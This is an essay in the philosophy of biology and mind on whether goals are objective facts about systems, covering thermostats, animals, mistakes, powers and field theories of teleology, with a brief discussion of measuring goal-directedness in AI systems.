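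Rosenblueth and Wiener describe a weapon that kills innocent people against its designer's wishes. If the designer insists that the weapon is seeking the enemy, he is wrong about what it is trying to do, even if he built it for that purpose.

Trusting the weapon's results but not the bird's is presumably consistent, because the two differ in what they would do next. If the innocent people ran, the weapon would turn and follow them. If a wounded animal tried to crawl away, the bird would probably strike again, which it would have no reason to do if it had wanted only to wound.

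### What would an observer be wrong about?

An observer can be wrong about a system's goal only if there is a fact about what the goal is. Realists think there is such a fact, and that it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Nagel looked for it in how the system is organised, while Adams looked for it in an inner representation. Barandiaran and Rama, who connect goals to how an organism maintains itself, also regard goals as real.

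Projectivists hold that people read goals into nature, much as they see faces in clouds. Okasha gives several reasons to take this view seriously. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its home stream through quite different processes, which may have little in common except that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none.

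These reasons are not decisive. System-property theorists always expected the mechanisms to differ, just as a wine glass and a biscuit are both fragile for different reasons. And people's tendency to see goals where there are none doesn't show that no system has goals. Okasha's more serious argument is that a system's actual behaviour is compatible with many goals. He doubts that adding hypothetical behaviour will solve the problem, and thinks it better to look inside the system.

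Okasha's answer also depends on the part of biology being discussed. The mid-century debate covered processes in systems ranging from embryos to engines. He doubts that all these processes share an objective property, unless each turns out to involve an inner state representing its endpoint.

Researchers on animal minds ask the narrower question of whether some animals act from states like beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks some probably do, because they are related to us and have similar nervous systems. In these cases, it can be literally true that the animal has a goal.

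Evolutionary biologists often write as if organisms were agents with plans. They might say, for example, that a female rat kills her malformed offspring because she doesn't want to waste resources on them. Okasha regards this as a useful metaphor because most of an organism's traits serve the single end of surviving and reproducing. The metaphor fails when an organism's traits serve conflicting ends. An ant infected by a parasitic liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which helps the fluke complete its life cycle but doesn't benefit the ant.

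Dennett's view lies between realism and projectivism. *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) quotes his definition of the *intentional stance*, which is to treat something as if it were a rational agent that chose its actions by considering its beliefs and desires. Dennett ties having a goal to how well taking this stance predicts behaviour, and recognises no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it.

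Dennett's view still allows observers to be wrong. Someone who thinks the jammed heater is trying to keep the room warm will wrongly expect it to respond to a cold spell. But if two attributions predict equally well, there may be no further fact that makes one correct. The choice between attributions for Ehring's bird therefore depends on which predictions we count. "It wants to wound" predicts the bird's behaviour well on ordinary hunts, but "it wants to kill and aims badly" does better if we include what the bird would do with prey so frail that a scratch would kill it.

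### The argument that nobody can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no test of goal-directedness is objective. They discuss tests of a system's behaviour and tests of its internal workings. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that might develop goals nobody gave them, but most of their examples are about mice.

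Among behavioural accounts, they mainly criticise the score that MacDermott and colleagues developed, which measures how well a goal predicts a system's choices. Their first example is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every route is equally useless for finding cheese, so the mouse scores 0, but so would any other mouse in that grid, whatever it did. The score therefore can't show whether this mouse is looking for cheese.

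They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that whether the mouse's choices affect the outcome depends on how the modeller describes those choices. Rajcic and Søgaard think such problems are fairly easy to fix. For example, Tom Everitt and colleagues have proposed measuring what a system can do before asking how far it uses that ability for a given task.

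The next step concerns how finely we describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or just to secure it for later. In general, suppose that a list of conditions describes one goal and that adding a condition describes another:

*S* = { *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ } and *S′* = { *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, *p*ₙ₊₁ }

If a mouse has only ever eaten cheese before sunset, its behaviour so far fits the goals "eat cheese" and "eat cheese before sunset" equally well.

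Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. To calculate the best moves, a modeller has to assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Treating each mouse as if it were alone makes the calculation easier but leaves out how the mice influence each other.

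Looking inside the system raises other difficulties. Two systems can have the same goal but different mechanisms, so an inner state that goes with wanting cheese in one mouse may be missing in another mouse that also wants cheese. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings, so a mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard support this part of the argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task using only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The program did no better than chance, and a more flexible type of program also failed. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in such networks.

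They conclude that a measurement shows how well a system fits the model we use to describe it, not an underlying property of the system. They add that followers of Dennett should accept this from the start, because he holds that several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

### No fact, or no access to it?

The experiment is weak evidence that there are no facts about goals. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the failure may be due to the programs they used. They could tell that the programs did no better than chance only because they knew which task each network had learned. Someone who didn't know could probably have found out by giving the network examples from both tasks and seeing which set it sorted well. Since the weights determine how a network sorts examples, they contained the information even though the programs didn't find it.

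The two mice also show only that a goal can be hard to measure. In most chess positions nobody can calculate the best move, but it doesn't follow that no move is best. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. Okasha criticises Nagel for confusing what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Even someone who thinks goals consist in conditionals can distinguish the two, because a conditional about a hunt that never happened may be true even if nobody can check it.

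The mouse that seeks something yellow is a problem for system-property theorists, who hold that goals depend only on a system's own organisation. But it doesn't make goals depend on the observer, because a fact about a system can depend on things outside it and still be objective, just as whether a man is an uncle depends on other people.

How finely to describe a goal is a more serious problem. An experimenter could answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions. She could replace the cheese and see whether the mouse goes after the new piece, or lock the cheese away until evening and see whether the mouse still comes. But some questions may have no answer, such as whether a mouse that has never encountered two brands of cheddar wants one in particular. This makes the mouse's goal vague, but not a matter of opinion. Even if there is no fact about which brand the mouse wants, it can still be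 a fact that the mouse is after the food and not the pebble beside it.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also right that a score depends on the modeller's choices, such as how much weight to give each disturbance. Changing these weights can reverse which of two systems counts as more goal-directed, which a change of units, such as from metres to feet, could not do. So there may be no single objective amount of goal-directedness, even if there are facts about particular goals.

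McGregor and Chrisley give a reason to think that attributing goals is more than a human habit. They imagine a scientist with no tendency to see minds or purposes in anything, who studies a strange blob beside a slope. A ball rolls down the slope and, within five seconds, drops from one of two chutes 10 cm apart. In over 90% of trials, the blob is under the correct chute by the time the ball drops.

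Suppose the blob never moves faster than 2 cm per second, and the scientist knows the ball will come out on the left. She expects the blob to be under the left chute at five seconds, so at three seconds it must be within 4 cm of that spot. The midpoint between the chutes is 5 cm away, so the blob must already be on the left side. She uses where the blob will end up to predict what it will do first, without knowing anything about its insides. McGregor and Chrisley think this is the core of explaining behaviour by goals.

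Their argument makes it hard to dismiss goals as a projection, since the scientist has nothing to project. But it doesn't show that the blob has exactly one goal, because she would make the same prediction whether the goal was to get under the chute or to get to where the ball will land.

Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments show that our access to goals is limited and that some questions about them may have no exact answer, but they don't show that there are no facts about goals. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings.

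### When the system makes the mistake

If systems can make mistakes, what they do is sometimes a poor guide to what they are trying to do. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) put mistakes at the centre of their account in *Mistakes in action*, arguing that a goal-directed activity is one that can go well or badly. To go well, it has to happen when the organism needs it and not at other times, and with the right strength.

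The main example from Hill and colleagues is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that help form a clot, detect injuries indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that touches the blood when a vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker* for injury. Responding to a marker is fast but allows mistakes. A fatty deposit in an artery can present the same sequence when there is no injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery. A different mistake would occur if platelets responded to an altered sequence that was a poor sign of injury.

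In 1984, Matthen and Levy used mistakes of this kind against Nagel. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells, and they argued that Nagel would have to call destroying the body the goal of this behaviour. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents. The attack goes wrong because the immune system can't distinguish the markers on some body cells from those of an infection.

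It is natural to call the immune system's response a mistake, but we need a reason to, because the response would be correct if the system's goal were to destroy whatever carries those markers. Hill and colleagues assume that organisms have survival goals, such as fighting infection, and judge responses by whether they serve those goals. A missile that chases a decoy flare has no survival goals. Everything it would do fits the goal of reaching the hottest thing nearby, so we seem to need its designer's intentions to call the chase a mistake.

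Barandiaran and Rama see a similar problem with defining a goal as the state toward which a system tends. A system could then never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. This is one reason they require goal-directed behaviour to end appropriately. After a failure, an animal may adjust its method or try another, while a washing machine stuck on one program repeats it.

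### The infant who reaches for the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on the A-not-B error, in which an infant who has seen an adult hide a toy at place B still reaches for place A. In the standard task, the infant is 8 to 12 months old, has already found the toy at A at least three times, and has to wait a few seconds before searching.

Infants are more likely to make the error after more trials at A and, up to a point, after a longer delay. Older infants need a longer delay to make it, about five seconds at ten months compared with three at eight months. This form of the error disappears at around twelve months.

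Barandiaran and Rama trace the infant's lack of coordination to two kinds of memory. Memory of earlier movements draws the infant toward A, while short-term memory of where the object was last hidden draws it toward B. The infant may then look toward B while moving toward A.

This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that the infant believes the toy is at A. Infants do much better if they stand for the B trial after sitting for the earlier ones, and it would be odd if standing up changed their beliefs about the toy. In another experiment, infants who had learned to go left to A moved to the other side of the table, so that B was now on their left. They went left again and found the toy, whereas infants who thought it was at A would have gone right.

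Infants' behaviour after searching at A suggests that they wanted the toy. They look more at the people around them just after searching in the wrong place, which Barandiaran and Rama take as a sign that they expected to find the toy there. Psychologists also told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants then go straight on to B, though the two found little published evidence of this. If we considered only plasticity and persistence during the search, we might conclude that the infants' goal was to reach A, because they changed course and followed the box at A when experimenters moved it while they were on their way.

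Conditionals can therefore sometimes distinguish a mistake from a different goal, if some of them describe what follows the mistake. We can say that the infant would look elsewhere if the toy were not at A, and would stop looking if it were, without mentioning a goal. Learning can help in the same way. Hill and colleagues describe how the worm *C. elegans* approaches some harmful bacteria because they smell like food, but learns to avoid the smell after experience with the bacteria. This suggests that the worm was not pursuing the smell for its own sake.

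But some systems never correct themselves. The wasp drowns, and a missile that has hit a flare can't try again. *Goal-directedness* suggests describing an agent's limits along with its goal: for example, the wasp wants sugar but doesn't recognise the trap. With enough limits, however, any goal will fit any behaviour. We could equally say that the wasp was trying to leave the garden but didn't know where the garden ended. So we need evidence for the limits that doesn't depend on the goal we have chosen.

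### Observations that would correct an error

An observer can test whether a system has a goal at all by creating a situation in which the outcome will occur only if the system responds. Cooling the air in the cave would expose both visitors' errors. The walker could change direction and see whether the plover's display changed too. Ristau found that plovers' displays closely follow the predator's position and movement.

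A system may also fail to respond because it can't. In that case, it helps to make the task easier. We could give the weak chess player a weaker opponent, or give a man straining at a heavy weight a lighter one.

An observer can check whether she has named the wrong goal by separating outcomes that usually occur together. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Wright thought this movement served to keep their oxygen supply steady, but that their goal was to stay in light of constant brightness. Experimenters can check the goal by using artificial light to change the brightness without the usual change in oxygen. Okasha adds that the real benefit is probably avoiding predators, but this doesn't affect the test.

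Another method is to make an outcome less attractive. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson considers a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. An experimenter then conditions the rat to dislike the food. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson counts the pressing as a habit. If it stops, that is evidence it was pressing to get the food.

An observer can test for a limit by removing it. *Goal-directedness* gives the example of an animal that can't tell sweet berries from poisonous ones. Suppose that a sweet berry is worth 2 to the animal, a poisonous one is worth −100, and one berry in twenty is poisonous. The average value of eating a berry is then

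0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−100) = −3.1

An animal that cannot tell sweet berries from poisonous ones does well to avoid both. An observer who can tell them apart may conclude that the animal dislikes sweet berries. She could dye the poisonous ones blue and give the animal time to learn what the colour means. If it then began to eat the sweet ones, she would know that she had been wrong about what it wanted.

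No such experiment could reveal one possible error. An animal might behave in every respect as if it acted from beliefs and desires without having any. Okasha points out that if there is a real difference between this animal and one that has them, no test of behaviour could detect it, because the two are defined as behaving identically.

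## Do goals make the conditionals true, or the conditionals make the goals?

The same plasticity conditionals could be true of an animal that acts from beliefs and desires and of one that only seems to, presumably for different reasons. We can ask what makes any system's conditionals true. Scheffler's dog is pawing at the door of a cave and would go out if the door opened. The door hasn't opened, so the conditional can't be true because of anything the dog has done outside. Tugby, following Armstrong, thinks such truths cannot "hang on air" and that something about the dog or the world must make them true.

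The obvious candidate for what makes the conditionals true is the dog's goal of getting out. This puts reductionists in a dilemma, which Tugby compares to the one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Either goals make the conditionals true, or the conditionals make it true that a system has a goal. Reductionists who define goals by conditionals need the second answer. But if the dog would go out *because* its goal is to get out, their explanation is circular.

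### The mechanism answer

The best reply is that a mechanism makes the conditionals true, and we can describe it without mentioning goals. If we know how much the metals in a thermostat's strip expand as they warm, how powerful the heater is and how fast the room loses heat, we can use physics to work out how warm the room would be in any weather. A similar explanation for the dog would be much longer, and nobody can give it yet, but it would presumably mention nerves and muscles rather than purposes.

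A reductionist can agree that the dog would go out because of its goal, and add that the goal is a state of the dog's brain. In the same way, a gas's temperature explains a thermometer's reading even if temperature reduces to the motion of molecules. So the dilemma is a problem only for those who define goals by conditionals and then need goals to explain those conditionals.

The mechanism answer is useful even if nobody ever finds an exact definition. Nobody can define a traffic jam exactly by the positions and speeds of cars, but a jam contains nothing besides slow cars on a road. Similarly, if the dog's body, its surroundings and the laws of nature determine everything it would do, repeated failures to define goal pursuit give us no reason to think the dog has some further ingredient.

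The answer doesn't explain which outcome counts as the goal. Suppose someone puts a small lamp beside the thermostat, so that its strip stays 3 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat now holds the strip at 20°C and the room at 17°C. If its goal is to keep the room at 20°C, the lamp has made it fail. If its goal is to keep the strip at 20°C, it is succeeding, and the warm room on other days was a by-product. We can work out from the mechanism what happens with and without the lamp, but not which description of the goal is right.

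We could accept that there is no answer for a thermostat, but that is harder to accept for a cat at a mousehole. A reductionist may reasonably expect the cat's brain to differ depending on whether it is after a mouse or cream. But brain states have many effects, and the reductionist still needs a principle for picking out which effect is the goal.

### Goals as powers

The mechanism answer also assumes that metals expand when heated, which is itself a disposition. Philosophers disagree about where such dispositions come from. Categoricalists think that an object's properties determine only what it is like, and that separate laws of nature, which could have been different, determine what it does. Powers theorists think the properties themselves determine what an object is disposed to do, so anything with mass must be disposed to resist acceleration. They argue, among other things, that we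 learn about properties only through their effects, so it is hard to see how we could know about properties if they were wholly separate from dispositions.

A power, in this sense, is a disposition understood as a real property that does not consist in conditionals. For powers theorists, a glass would break if struck because it is fragile, not the other way round. Tugby proposes the same order of explanation for goals. On his view, having a goal is having a plastic and persistent power, and the conditionals are symptoms of the goal, as spots are symptoms of measles. Spots are good evidence of measles, but a patient can have the disease before any appear. Likewise, a cat can be after a mouse even when its owner's salmon makes the conditional about the mouse false.

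This proposal keeps much of what system-property theorists wanted. A system has its goals because of what it is like now, and a missile can have a goal without a designer's intention. A system can also have a power without exercising it. Tugby distinguishes a missile in its holding bay, whose goal-directedness is latent, from one actively seeking a target. This distinction suggests an answer to Scheffler's problem of multiple goals. While the cat crouches at the mousehole, its power to catch mice is active and its power to get cream is latent.

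But the cat that lies at the mousehole for the warmth of a hot pipe also has both powers, and it isn't hunting. Before anything comes out of the hole, we can't say which power a cat is exercising unless we know what its behaviour is directed at. So the proposal depends on an account of what it is for a power, or its exercise, to be directed at something.

### Three accounts of how a power points at its effect

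George Molnar (2003) compared powers with thoughts. A thought can be about a unicorn although there are no unicorns, and salt can have the power to dissolve although it never gets wet. Molnar concluded that powers have intentionality, which most philosophers attribute only to minds, and that even electrons have a physical form of it. On this view, failure is unsurprising, because a missile that never hits anything is still in a state directed at hitting its target. Interference doesn't change what the state is directed at, so if a pane of glass stops the cat, the cat's power is still a power to catch mice.

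Alexander Bird, whose objections Tugby largely accepts, replied in 2007 that powers share only some features of thoughts. Both can be directed at something that doesn't exist. But a thought can also leave details out, as when someone thinks of a glass on the bar without thinking of any particular spot. Molnar saw a parallel in an electron whose final position nobody can predict. Bird answered that Molnar had confused a thought about no definite position with a process that ends in one definite position or another by chance.

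Thoughts also depend on how their objects are described. Tugby's example is Sapna, who believes that George Orwell wrote *1984* but not that Eric Blair did, though they were the same man. Bird denies that powers depend on descriptions in this way. If he is right, powers cannot explain how a child could have the goal of drawing a shape with three sides rather than one with three angles, because the two goals differ only in how she thinks of the shape.

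Bird's own account treats directedness as a relation between properties. Fragility stands in this relation to being struck and to breaking. Philosophers call this relation second-order because it holds between the properties themselves, not between a particular glass and a particular breaking. We can draw the properties as points and the relations as arrows, and each power gets its identity from its place in the network. A glass that never breaks is no problem for this account, because the arrow runs from fragility to breaking in general. Protecting one glass with a spell or packing material doesn't remove the arrow. Similarly, a falcon's power would point to catching prey even if that falcon never catches any.

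Armstrong objected that a power that never has its effect seems to point "to a thing that does not exist". If nothing soluble had ever dissolved, there would be no dissolving for solubility to point to. Tugby, who has defended a relational account himself, gives a Platonist answer: dissolving is a type of event, and types exist as abstract objects even when they have no instances. Aristotelians accept only types with at least one instance. Their view covers a falcon that always misses, since other falcons have caught pigeons. It is less clear how it would cover the astronomers who looked for Vulcan, a planet nobody has ever found.

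The third account is Kroll's. In *Teleological Dispositions*, he argues that the directedness of dispositions explains their connection with conditionals. He takes directedness at an end to be basic, so he doesn't define it, but he does set out what follows from it. Tugby quotes his principles, which are roughly these:

- To be disposed to break when struck is to be in a state directed at the end that one breaks when struck.
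- When something activates a disposition, either the effect occurs immediately or a process directed at that effect begins.
- If a process directed at an end were to continue without interruption, the end would come about.

When the glass comes down in front of the cat, it interrupts a process that would otherwise have ended with a dead mouse. If the owner's salmon distracts the cat before it pounces, no such process begins, but the cat was in the directed state until then. Reductionists had trouble saying what an interruption is without mentioning goals. Kroll can mention them, because he isn't trying to define directedness by conditionals.

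But his last principle fits some goals badly. The machine that overshoots a light by more on each swing will never reach it, however long the process continues uninterrupted. Tugby allows that a system's own features can interfere with its powers, so he could say that the machine has the power to reach the light but its bad setting interferes. This is less plausible for the man who is too weak to lift a weight, because nothing is interfering with his strength and he simply doesn't have enough of it.

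### Does an electron have a goal?

Kodaj objects that accounts like Molnar's attribute goals to things that lack them. On these accounts, an electron's power to repel other negatively charged particles is directed at repelling them. But an electron doesn't strive to repel them, and there are no better or worse ways for it to do so. Kodaj grants that we could stretch the word "teleology" to cover electrons, just as we could stretch "leg" to cover tails and say that dogs have five legs.

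Tugby replies that all powers are directed at ends, but only some are directed at *goals*. A falcon's power to catch prey is goal-directed because it belongs to a complex system and is plastic and persistent, whereas an electron's charge is only end-directed. Nancy Cartwright, by contrast, is willing to call every power goal-directed. Tugby is inclined to require only a fairly low degree of plasticity and persistence, but he leaves the exact boundary open.

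This answers Kodaj's objection, but the falcon now differs from the electron only in the same two properties that Nagel used, so the old disputes about marbles and pendulums return. Directedness can't help settle them, because electrons have it too. It must mainly serve to determine which outcome a system is pursuing when it fails.

### Goals that no power could reach

Ehring imagined a man called Smith who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. If Smith has this goal, it is hard to believe that he has a power to achieve it. Barbara Vetter thinks there are no powers to do impossible things, while Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan think there are some. Tugby suggests that Platonism can help. Scientists reason about frictionless surfaces, which he thinks the laws of nature may rule out, and he takes this as a reason to believe that being frictionless exists as a type. Travelling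 faster than light could also exist as a type, and Smith's behaviour could be directed at it.

Even if the type exists, we still need to know what connects Smith to it, and the natural answer is that he is thinking about it. Tugby also doubts that there are types for logically impossible outcomes, such as squaring the circle. He says these cases might require a separate kind of goal-directedness, which depends on an agent's intentions rather than on powers. Powers would then explain a missile's goal and perhaps a falcon's, but not Hobbes's, and the theory would no longer explain what all goals have in common.

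### What does directedness explain?

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman complain that Kroll's basic notion of directedness is no easier to understand than that of a disposition. Tugby has some sympathy with this, which is partly why he adds the Platonic types. These types explain what a power is directed at, but not why a system's power is directed at one type rather than another.

Every theory must leave something unexplained, and physicists don't define charge in simpler terms either. But they have good reason to believe in charge, because it helps them predict how particles move. We can already predict everything the thermostat will do from its strip, switch and heater. Perhaps we need powers to explain why the metals expand, but that is a reason to believe that the parts have powers, not that the whole thermostat has a further power directed at a warm room.

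Tugby would answer that properties of whole systems have explanatory value of their own. A biologist who wants to know what the thymus does will learn little from a description of its electrons. That is a good reason to describe a thermostat as regulating temperature, but reductionists can accept this description and still deny that anything beyond the mechanism makes it true.

In the case of the lamp beside the thermostat, two realists could agree about the mechanism and about every conditional, yet disagree about whether the thermostat's power is directed at a warm room or a warm strip. No experiment would show which of them was right. A fact about the thermostat's goal that made no difference to anything it did or would do is much harder to believe in than other facts that nobody will ever know, because those usually once left traces or had effects.

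### A disposition that does not reduce to the parts

Kodaj separates whether a system has a goal from whether that goal reduces to something else. His basic definition, which both sides can accept, says that having a goal is having a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it. He then defines "spooky teleology", the kind that modern science supposedly abolished, by adding the condition that this disposition does not reduce to properties of the system's parts or of other things.

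A thermostat fails the added condition, because its tendency to keep the room warm reduces to what the strip, switch and heater do. But Tugby suggests that even a thermostat may have an irreducible dispositional character. He accepts that a system's powers can depend on the powers of its parts but denies that this makes them reducible to those powers.

Whether anything satisfies Kodaj's condition for irreducible goals depends on whether some wholes are strongly emergent, meaning that they have properties that don't reduce to those of their parts. He mentions organisms, minds and societies as candidates and says that arguments for emergence are easy to find, but he doesn't defend one, so he leaves open whether any goals are irreducible.

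In the most extreme case, a rat's disposition to reach the food wouldn't reduce even to the rat's other properties. The rat would still get there if it came in by the north entrance, if it came in by the south entrance, or if it had to cross a hurdle, but no mechanism would connect these conditionals. They would have only the food in common. Kodaj concludes that the goal would then help explain what the rat does, so this would be a clear case of a goal making the conditionals true.

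One could object that a shared feature need not explain anything. People born on 4 March share a birthday, but the date doesn't explain why any of them was born. Kodaj could answer that the rat's disposition is a single property, not a list someone has put together. But real rats are probably not like this. A rat that lost its sense of smell would find the food less reliably, which is some evidence that its disposition depends on its nose.

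### Guidance from outside the system

The views so far look for the basis of a goal mainly inside the system. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, look to its surroundings. They argue that a goal-directed thing moves or develops within a larger *field* that guides it. A homing torpedo, for example, follows the sound that spreads from a ship. The torpedo is plastic and persistent because the sound can guide it from wherever it starts or wanders within range.

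They argue that inner mechanisms are not enough. A sunflower has mechanisms that turn its head, but these contain no information about where the sun is until light reaches them. Similarly, they argue, the genes in one cell of an embryo carry no information about where that cell is in the body. In fruit flies, cells release molecules that form gradients across the whole embryo, and these gradients guide how it divides into segments and where its head and limbs form.

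On this view, the mechanism and the field together make the conditionals true. If a wave had pushed the torpedo sideways, the torpedo would have turned back toward the ship, but only because it would still have been within range of the sound. System-property theorists can accept much of this, since Nagel's definition allows for the state of the environment. They would find it harder to accept that an exact duplicate of the torpedo in a silent sea lacks part of what gives the original its goal.

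A field can also be inside an organism if it surrounds the smaller thing it guides. For example, an embryo's gradients are inside the embryo but outside each cell. McShea and Babcock suggest that fields in the brain may guide people's wants and intentions. They need something like this to explain the search for Vulcan, because a planet that doesn't exist produces no field.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, explain how a larger thing can direct a smaller one without fixing where the smaller one goes at each moment. Helium atoms in a drifting balloon on average go wherever the balloon goes, but each can move anywhere inside it, even if physical laws determine every collision. They think such freedom matters because having a goal requires the possibility of failure. They say a lion that always caught the gazelle would have no need to try. That seems too strong,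 since a person who never fails to tie her shoelaces is still trying to tie them.

Babcock and McShea reject reductionism, by which they mean the claim that science can explain everything at a single level, as if particle physics could explain economics. They also hold that everything that exists depends on the physical. Nagel's kind of reduction doesn't require a single level. We can describe the light around a sunflower, and the cells that respond to it, without mentioning a purpose at either level. So even if the field view is true, goals could still consist in facts that don't involve goals.

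Fields also leave open which outcome is the goal. One of McShea and Babcock's examples is a dung beetle, which rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles won't steal it. At night, it steers by the Milky Way. But the beetle isn't trying to reach the Milky Way, and the same stars could guide a beetle rolling its ball the opposite way. To find out where the beetle is going, we have to look at how it uses the stars, which depends at least partly on the beetle.
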